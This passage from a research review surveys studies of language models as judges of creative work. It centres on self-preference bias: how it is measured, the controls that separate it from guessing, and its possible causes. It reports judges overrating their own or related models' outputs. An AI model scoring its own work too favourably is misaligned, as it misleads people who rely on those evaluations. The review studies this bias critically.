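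Small models trained on 43,827 pairs of stories were tested on 2,480 other pairs. The best of them chose the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training. Training models to explain their choice before giving it lowered accuracy to 72%.

The advantage was smaller for stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Stories by the same model may be too similar for readers to care much about the ranking, or crowdworkers may have different tastes from Reddit users. A judge that works well on human-written stories may be much less useful for choosing among a model's own drafts.

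Xia and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, Grok-3 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57%. A small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 54% to 75% after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The preferences used in the test came partly from four other language models. People checked these models' rankings, or replaced them where the models disagreed strongly. The test may therefore favor judges that share other models' preferences. In the same study, existing judges trained for general use tended to favor machine-written stories over human-written ones.

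GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written some of the stories they judged. Among these studies, only this one and the test of Beluga and Mistral clearly had models score their own stories. The judges' overall accuracy doesn't show whether they favored their own stories. Testing that would require checking whether a judge wrongly picks its own story more often than other judges wrongly pick the same story.

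## Does a model score its own work too high?

Many models score their own work too high, but usually by much less than early studies suggested, and some score it too low. Most of the evidence comes from answers to questions rather than from stories or game levels. Showing that a high score is biased rather than deserved requires a separate measure of quality, and answers are easier to check. In the most careful comparison so far, judges often voted for their own wrong answers, but on average they voted for other models' wrong answers almost as often.

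### Counting votes for oneself

In the simplest test, a judge model sees two unsigned answers to the same question, one its own and one by another model, and researchers count how often it picks its own. In their 2023 paper introducing MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues discussed a possible "self-enhancement" bias. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models favored their own summaries of news articles.

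A model that often picks its own work over another model's isn't necessarily biased, because its work may be better. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of game levels, each containing one of its own and one by a weaker model, and picks its own in 90. If its levels are better in 90 pairs, it may have made no mistakes, but if they are better in only 60, it has picked its own 30 more times than it should have.

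### Answers that a program can check

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Eleven open models answered 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and a set of programming tasks. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

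The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of these choices were correct. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the eleven models, chose its own, it was right 97% of the time.

The results looked worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers at a higher rate than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

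The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of seven percentages, one for each opponent, and some of them probably come from only a few cases, because a strong model is rarely wrong on a problem that a much weaker one gets right. Five of the percentages are exactly 100%. The other two are 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, two of the stronger opponents.

The opponent also mattered on general knowledge questions. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with a correct one, it chose its own 21% of the time if the correct answer came from GPT-4o and 100% of the time if it came from Llama-3.2-1B. The judge wasn't told which model wrote each answer, so the difference must come from the answers themselves or from the questions. A tiny model's correct answer may be a lucky guess with poor reasoning, so a judge could have good reason to reject it.

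A more basic problem with interpreting these figures is that if a model got a question wrong, it may not understand the question well enough to judge anyone's answer. It might then pick its own answer because it makes the same mistake again, or because it is guessing.

### Gold scores for open-ended answers

Most creative work has no answer key. For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and a gold judge:

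DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

The gold win rate came from a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which decided each pair by majority vote. A positive score means the judge gave its own outputs more wins than the panel gave them.

One of their comparisons shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by each model. Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave them 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Without the panel's figure, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself mildly, because Llama gave the same answers only 50.0%.

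As a check on the panel, people also judged 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the pairs according to the panel and 63% according to the people. The panel and the people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, a kappa of about 0.43. The DBG score uses averages, so the similar win rates matter more here than agreement on individual pairs, but with only 100 pairs the human win rate is uncertain by nine or ten points either way.

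Small models seemed to be the most biased. Compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), overrated its own answers by 41.7 points. The 14-billion-parameter version overrated its own by only 2.1 points, which may be noise. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

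Random guessing could explain the score of 41.7 without any favoritism. If the smallest model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and the model picked winners at random, it would give itself 50% of the wins, for a DBG score of 42. A judge that guesses will overrate any weak set of answers, which usually includes a weak model's own.

### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from favoritism by adding a control. They first split the bias into two parts, which are easiest to see in an invented example. A judge and a rival each make a level on 100 themes, and a trusted check finds the judge's level better on 60 of them. The judge then votes on all 100 pairs:

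| | Judge's level is better | Rival's level is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own level | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Votes for the rival's level | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy as a generator, meaning the share of pairs in which its own level is better, is 0.6. It votes for itself in 70 pairs and deserves to win 60, so its bias is 0.10. The same figure follows from two kinds of mistake. Unearned credit is how often the judge votes for its own level when that level is worse, here 16 out of 40, or 0.4. Unrecognized merit is how often it votes against its own level when that level is better, here 6 out of 60, or 0.1. The formula is:

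bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognized merit

= 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If the judge had rejected 16 of its 60 better levels instead of 6, the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still have chosen 16 worse levels of its own. The DBG score measures this overall bias, so a score near zero doesn't rule out that a judge sometimes chooses its own work when it is worse.

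The control then tests whether the unearned credit depends on authorship. On the 40 themes where the rival's level is better, the researcher replaces the judge's level with one by a third model that is also worse than the rival's. Suppose the judge votes for these substitutes 35% of the time. It voted for its own worse levels 40% of the time, so only 5 percentage points, or 2 of the 16 undeserved votes, are specific to its own work. The judge would probably have made the other 14 mistakes whoever had written the level.

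Roytburg and colleagues calculated this difference for each question, using the judge's probability of voting each way rather than a single verdict, and then averaged the results. When several other models had also given a worse answer, they averaged over all of those models. They presented every pair in both orders. They then tested whether the average difference was significantly above zero.

### What remains of the bias

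The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, including the study of news summaries and those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues. In 37,448 comparisons, votes for other models' inferior answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% that was specific to the judge's own answers. (The abstract is worded as if the 89.6% belonged to the results that stayed significant, but the introduction and conclusion make the meaning clear.)

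In an unweighted average over the 54 combinations of judge and task in the main results table, judges gave their own inferior answers a 39.5% chance of winning, only 2.9 percentage points more than they gave other models' inferior answers. The difference was zero or negative in 21 combinations and significantly positive in 28. If no judge were biased, chance would produce about three significant results, so some of the bias is real. In the 28 significant combinations, the difference ranged from 1 to 23 points and averaged about 10.

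The next table covers the tasks with checkable answers. The first number in each cell is the average probability, in percent, that the judge voted for its own wrong answer. The number in brackets is how many percentage points higher that probability is than for other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 (−1.5) | 53.9 (+2.8) | 50.1 (−0.4) |
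| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 (+9.4) | 52.8 (+10.3) | 45.0 (+6.6) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 (−2.8) | 60.0 (+12.9) | 25.8 (+6.9) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 (+12.4) | 67.6 (+17.1) | 15.3 (+0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 (+20.0) | 62.0 (+19.3) | 25.8 (+10.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 (−5.1) | 18.7 (−12.6) | 28.0 (−0.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 (−4.7) | 35.5 (+0.3) | 29.6 (+1.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 (−2.1) | 46.8 (+7.3) | 37.8 (+6.5) |
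| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 (−3.8) | 65.4 (+23.3) | 38.7 (+9.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 (−1.6) | 33.9 (−5.9) | 22.9 (0.0) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 (+1.4) | 43.2 (+0.9) | 41.0 (+8.4) |

Qwen2.5-72B showed the most consistent self-preference, with an excess of 10 to 20 points on all three tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess in the study on general knowledge, but none in mathematics. Raw self-votes are a poor measure of bias. Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own wrong programming solutions half the time, but it voted for other models' wrong solutions just as often.

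The mathematics results for the larger Qwen models are each based on only 20 to 29 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point result is statistically significant, but the true figure could be quite different.

For the Qwen models, the control reverses the conclusion about size. On the open-ended questions, again compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the excess was −0.2 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, −2.3 for 3 billion, 3.3 for 7 billion, 9.2 for 14 billion and 11.9 for 32 billion. The smallest model, which had the huge DBG score, was choosing at random: it gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers a 50.0% chance. The 14-billion-parameter model favored its own inferior answers, even though its DBG score was near zero.

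The excess was also significant for every judge on the truthfulness questions (9 to 12 points) and on German-to-English translation (3 to 8 points). These tasks are closer to creative work than mathematics is, but their gold labels are less certain because they came from the panel of models.

### How good is the control?

The control assumes that the judge's answer and its substitute are equally bad. On open-ended tasks, the researchers know only that both are worse than the reference answer, so one could be much worse than the other.

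This could explain the strangest results. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for the substitutes. The substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 in GPT-4's case, and may have been better summaries, so the gap does not necessarily show that the judges were biased against themselves. Without these four results, the average excess rises from 2.9 to 4.8 points.

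On tasks with a correct answer, a judge might favor its own wrong answer because it judges that answer correct. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer. Averaged over the three tasks in the table, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. These averages aren't directly comparable with the table. Belief in the wrong answer therefore can't explain the whole preference, although the judge may still follow its own reasoning more easily.

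A judge whose votes were close to 50–50 on its own wrong answers usually split its votes about as evenly on other models' wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits the idea that most undeserved votes happen because the judge can't identify the correct answer.

### Newer judges disagree about the direction

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, without a gold answer for each pair. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the 20 models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

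A self-preference counted only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the researchers took two equally good answers by other models, designated one as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Judge | Picked itself both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
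| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | +15.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0 | 41.5 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6 | 38.8 | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three did neither. Scores differed even between versions of the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +22.6, while the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored +2.4.

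Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either of the two answers can be the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will still get a positive score. This is a preference for length rather than for the author, though it still counts as self-preference bias if the extra length doesn't make the answers better.

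Which answers count as "equally good" also depends on the standards GPT-5 and Gemini apply. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stricter than they are about something its own answers often fall short on, it will seem biased against itself.

The result can depend a lot on the task and the method. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess in Roytburg and colleagues' study, 23 points on general knowledge, but scored −15.1 here, on mostly open-ended questions.

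*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports widely varying results. On the ArenaHard benchmark, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, while the small model GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of questions, the range was −21% to +56%. The baseline is the other judges' ratings, not gold labels, so a judge with an extreme figure isn't necessarily wrong.

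The percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points for each win, and more for beating a stronger opponent. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted winners, but it would make all the percentages smaller.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found that on its main set of questions every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. Comparing rankings of the same answer is clearly better than counting wins, because the answer's quality is the same whoever ranks it. But the outside judges may have shared tastes or blind spots, so this method measures disagreement with a majority rather than error.

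By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when the judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. After corrections for quality and each judge's strictness, a small effect remained in the opposite direction. The judges scored selections rather than written text, so there was little writing style to favor, which may be why the result differs from most others. For the same reason, the study can't settle the question for stories.

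### Judges that look at pictures

Image captions are closer to creative writing, since many captions can suit the same picture. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models that process both images and text to each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without.

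The researchers first put every judge's average scores on the same scale so that strict and lenient judges could be compared. For each caption writer, they then calculated how many standard deviations each judge's score was above or below the average of all 12 judges. A result of 1 for a judge's own captions means that it rated them one standard deviation higher than the 12 judges did on average.

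All 12 judges overrated their own captions by this measure, both with and without references. If each judge were equally likely to overrate or underrate itself, all 12 would overrate themselves only about once in 4,000 attempts. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o's score was 0.55.

These numbers don't show how many points a judge adds to its own captions, because even a small difference produces a large score if the other 11 judges agree closely. With 12 judges the score can't go much above 3, so InternVL2.5-8B's result means that almost no other judge rated its captions as highly as it did, but its rating may have been only slightly higher than theirs.

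In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own caption far too high. It had mistaken pieces of wood for beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges gave the caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks, well above the 0.76 out of 1 it gave its own captions on average. Gemini may have misread the picture the same way when judging, in which case the high score would reflect that error rather than a preference for its own work.

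### Preference for related models

A judge may also favor the work of related models, such as other versions from the same company. This family preference is easy to mistake for self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, for instance, includes the judge itself when it calculates a family's preference, so the result doesn't show whether a related model would have the same bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem because its judges never score their own outputs.

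A judge's preference for models in its own family could also distort Roytburg and colleagues' control. If a judge favored those models' answers as much as its own, using one of them as the substitute would hide the bias. The researchers repeated the analysis without models from the judge's family and found little change.

Koyama and colleagues found signs of family preference. The four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of which were above average. Only one of the other 494 possible groups of four models had more above-average scores. LLaVA-1.5 also gave high scores to two later LLaVA models, which reused parts of it or data derived from its line. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favored each other, so sharing a company doesn't reliably predict which models will favor each other.

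The most recent test of family preference uses much stronger models. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from an online forum where the person who sets a puzzle also confirms the right answer. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, decided only whether each model's answer matched the reference answer.

At first, a program produced the references by copying the first hidden passage from the confirmed solution. When a solution had several hidden passages, as most did, the first was a reasoning step rather than the answer about 10% of the time. With these references, Opus 4.8 gave Claude models an accuracy 1.4 points higher than the other two judges did on average. When a model extracted complete answers to use as references instead, the gap fell to 0.3 points, and no judge differed from the other two by as much as one point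 for related or unrelated models.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that vague references let a judge favor models from its own family and that clean references prevent this. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. On 255 puzzles, 1.4 points is three or four puzzles per model. Without the matching figure for unrelated models, the original gap could also mean that Opus 4.8 was more lenient with all models when the reference was vague. One of the two judges it was compared with was another Claude model, so the comparison would hide any preference the two share.

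A judge can be very lenient without favoring any model family. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, when used to judge answers by open models, scored them 14 points higher than Opus 4.8 did, but it was equally lenient toward every family.

References may also help less when there is no single right answer. In the captioning study, adding human-written references coincided with a fall in GPT-4o's self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64.

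## What could make a model favour its own text?

Some judges choose an inferior answer more often when they wrote it than when another model did. This may be because the judge recognizes its own writing, finds it easy to predict, prefers its style or repeats a mistake it made when writing. It might also be guessing, which can look like favouritism. More than one of these explanations can apply, and most experiments can separate only some of them.

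### Recognizing its own writing

A model might favour its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. GPT-4 answered the authorship question correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

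The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries of 500 articles and tested them on the rest. After training, both models were right more than 90% of the time. The better a version recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The same line also fit control versions, which were trained to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer at random, or to always answer "1".

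This fits the idea that recognition causes preference, but the training may have created the link. The recognition and preference prompts began with the same instructions, which told the model to reply with only "1" or "2". A model that has learned to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. The control versions can't rule this out, because none of them learned to pick its own summary.

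Training also made the models more confident. Both scores measure how much probability a model gives to its own summary. If a model already leaned slightly toward its own summaries on both questions, greater confidence alone would raise both scores.

Models without extra training are a better guide to ordinary use. Without it, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries it was most confident of having written, with Kendall correlations of 0.41 and 0.37 on the two collections. But some other feature, such as length, could influence both its preference and its confidence. And when GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost never claimed to have written it, even when it had. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that recognition is the cause.

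*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by Pombal, Rei and Martins, also links self-recognition to self-preference. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On programming tasks, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognized as its own and lower for the rest. This is still a correlation, since a judge may be more likely to claim work that looks right to it.

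### Text that is easy to predict

A judge might instead favour any text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for it to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking likely tokens.

If predictability causes the preference, a judge should rate equally predictable text from another source just as highly, and should not favour its own text when that text is hard to predict. If recognition is the cause, the judge should still favour its own text over equally predictable text from another source.

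Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared these predictions using 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had compared answers by two models. For six open models, they grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Most of the models favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At similar differences in perplexity, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, as the predictability account implies.

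The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether perplexity explains its bias, which was by far the largest of the eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Of the six models the researchers could analyse, only two had a clear self-preference. Newer Llama models also tended to favour predictable answers, but the collection had no answers by those models, so that test doesn't measure self-preference.

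Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. Their self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. A judge's own outputs may be the most predictable even within that quarter, so predictability could still be part of the explanation.

A model may also favour its own text because it applies the same standard when it writes and when it judges. This could explain one of GPT-4's disagreements with people. When a user asked for a list of "the blue items", GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed some common blue objects. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. Neither answer had an obvious error. The human rater and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

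### Shared style and training data

If a judge favours its own text because of its style, rewriting both answers in the same style should reduce its self-preference. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DBG score, used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers. When it made both answers more attractive, the DBG score of a basic version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. When it made them humorous, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9.

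Rewriting may also have evened out the quality of the answers. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 30% of the time, but the model picks winners at random when it judges. It gives itself 50% of the wins, so its DBG score is 20. If rewriting raises the deserved share to 43%, the score drops to 7, even though the model still picks at random.

The researchers also trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. The models then had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained separately. The paper also gives starting scores of 10.5 and 2.1, which probably belong to the base versions. Shared training should make both the models' answers and their judging standards more alike, so this test can't show which of the two affects the scores.

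Training can also create a preference between different models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to train a "student", and the three original models then judged the students against one another. (GPT-4o and the small poster-writing model described earlier had the same relationship.)

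The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. The final score is the mean for the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Score |
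|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the related model. When the researchers put a few of the answers in the student's prompt instead of training on them, the score was −2.7%. So the preference seems to depend on something students acquire in training.

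It is less clear that every judge favours its own student. Pairs of judges that included Gemini had average scores of 16% to 28%, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% with one type of student and 1.7% with the other. The score doesn't identify which judge in a pair is biased. If GPT-4o gave two students equal shares of the wins and Gemini gave its own student 80%, the score would be about 33%. Gemini's bias alone could therefore explain all the high scores.

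This study also suggests that self-preference doesn't require recognition. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small program trained to tell the three students' answers apart identified the right student 82% of the time. The answers did carry traces of the students' teachers, and a judge may respond to such traces without being able to identify the author.

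Some of these traces are in the style. In a later test, a small model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive features. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was changed, to 9.8% when the formatting was changed and to 11.2% when the wording was changed. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini, where changing the wording had little effect. The remaining preference could come from the content, or the rewriting may have missed part of the style.

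### Making the same mistake twice

If a model sealed off the key's room in the example dungeon because it misread its own layout, it may misread the layout the same way when judging the level, and pass it. It could do this without recognizing the level as its own or liking its style. It would probably also pass another model's level with the same flaw, and another model that makes the same mistake would pass this one. *Who Judges Matters* cites 2025 research in which judges favored models that behave like them, which could result from shared mistakes or shared style.

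Shared mistakes can't fully explain self-preference. As described earlier, some judges favoured their own wrong answers over other models' answers with the same wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues also found that preference leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on programming and writing. One might expect the opposite if judges mainly repeated factual errors.

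A model that judges its own story may also miss errors it made when writing it, such as giving dialogue to a character who has already died. But this can't explain why a judge would prefer its own story when both stories are consistent.

### When the judge doesn't know

A judge that is only guessing can seem to favor itself, as the smallest Qwen model did. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who may guess or rely on superficial clues in a multiple-choice exam on a subject they don't understand. Their control measures how many of a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with authorship, but it can't separate guessing from other causes. A judge that always prefers longer answers, or that shares a common misconception, will make the same mistakes about the substitutes. The 90% of self-preference that the control removes is therefore not all due to guessing.

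Uncertainty also can't explain why a judge would choose its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own 6.5 points more often, while two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, chose theirs 6.5 and 7.6 points less often.

### Changing the words

Researchers can test these explanations by changing a text or its stated author. The table shows what should happen to self-preference if each cause acted alone. If the judge were only guessing, none of the changes should have much effect.

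| Change | Recognition | Familiar style or wording | Shared mistake | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace two words in the judge's answer | Falls | Falls | No change | Fell |
| Have the judge reword the other answer | Falls | Falls | No change | Rose |
| Add a false author label | Follows the label | No change | No change | Often followed the label |

The first two results come from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025). Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages from fiction and magazines and give a short reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, and the analysis included only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

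Judges chose their own wrong answers less often after a separate model replaced two words in each with synonyms. Kimi K2 picked the correct answer in 32% of these cases, up from 29%, and Mistral Small in 34%, up from 27%. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the change mainly to weaker recognition, but their figures cast doubt on this. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% afterward, so the edits could hardly have weakened its recognition. In a test with programming solutions, restyling the code raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 23% to 55%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. These percentages seem to come from only 22 cases, but both results suggest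 that style can affect a judge's votes without affecting its ability to identify the author.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference rose, and judges became better at identifying their own answers. They conclude that when the style is the same, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with. If so, recognition tests partly measure agreement, because a judge asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it would give now. However, only the other model's answer was paraphrased, and this may have weakened its argument.

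In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's chosen option with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's option with reasoning written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning. This could mean that familiar writing can outweigh a judge's earlier belief. But a strong model may also write a better argument, especially for a correct answer.

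### Changing the author's name

Chae and colleagues tested how a stated author affects a model's judgement, without using any model-written text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The researchers matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally when neither was labelled.

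The judges then scored every selection under both a true and a false label. On a seven-point scale, they scored selections 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model". The actual author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which wasn't statistically significant. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores for unlabeled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, and six judges did both.

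In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results are also evidence against the familiarity explanation. In 51% of cases, a simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection, so the models differed in what they tended to select. But when the selections were unlabelled, the judges didn't favour their own after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness. This is some evidence against familiarity, but the study didn't measure how predictable the selections were to each judge.

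Real model names may have different effects, because judges can associate them with a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite a test with three commercial judges in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false, but only in one of the two news collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

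These experiments show that telling a judge who wrote a text can change the score it gives, but they can't show that a judge works out the author without a label.

### How much applies to stories and levels?

When questions have correct answers, most of a judge's undeserved votes for its own answers are mistakes it would make whoever had written them. Shared style is currently the best-supported cause of the rest, because researchers have created a preference through training and weakened it by rewriting answers. Agreement with the content probably matters too. A model's recognition of its own text and the text's predictability to the model are associated with self-preference, but neither seems sufficient to explain it.

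Hardly any of this research used stories. The models in Chae and colleagues' study chose ingredients for stories but didn't write any. Mahbub and Feng used passages of fiction, but their judges compared answers about the passages. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 identified its own ten-sentence fable less than half the time, so even its ability to recognize its own news summaries may not carry over to fiction.

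None of these experiments used game levels, although levels would make some of the tests easier. A researcher could replace every wall and floor symbol in a level, without changing a solver's result, and explain the new symbols to the judge. If the judge passed its own impossible levels less often after the change, the original symbols must have influenced its verdicts. If it passed them just as often, and also passed other models' levels with the same flaw, a shared mistake would be the more likely cause.

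## How much does the wording of the judging prompt change the score?

Rewording a judging prompt without changing its meaning alters a few percent of verdicts when the judge chooses between two options, and far more when it rates on a scale. Most altered ratings seem to move by only one point, so averages over many artefacts change less than individual scores. Changing the rating scale can have a bigger effect, because it may push many scores in the same direction. The experiments mostly used short texts such as summaries, chatbot answers and online comments, so the exact figures may not apply to stories or levels.

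### Four kinds of change

As an illustration, here are two made-up wordings of one request about the example dungeon:

```
Wording 1
Here is a dungeon level. X is a wall, a dot is floor, and P, K and D
are the player, the key and the door. How good is the design of this
level? Answer with a whole number from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good).
```

Wording 2
Rate the design quality of the dungeon level below. Use a whole number
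between 0 and 100, where 0 means very bad and 100 means very good.
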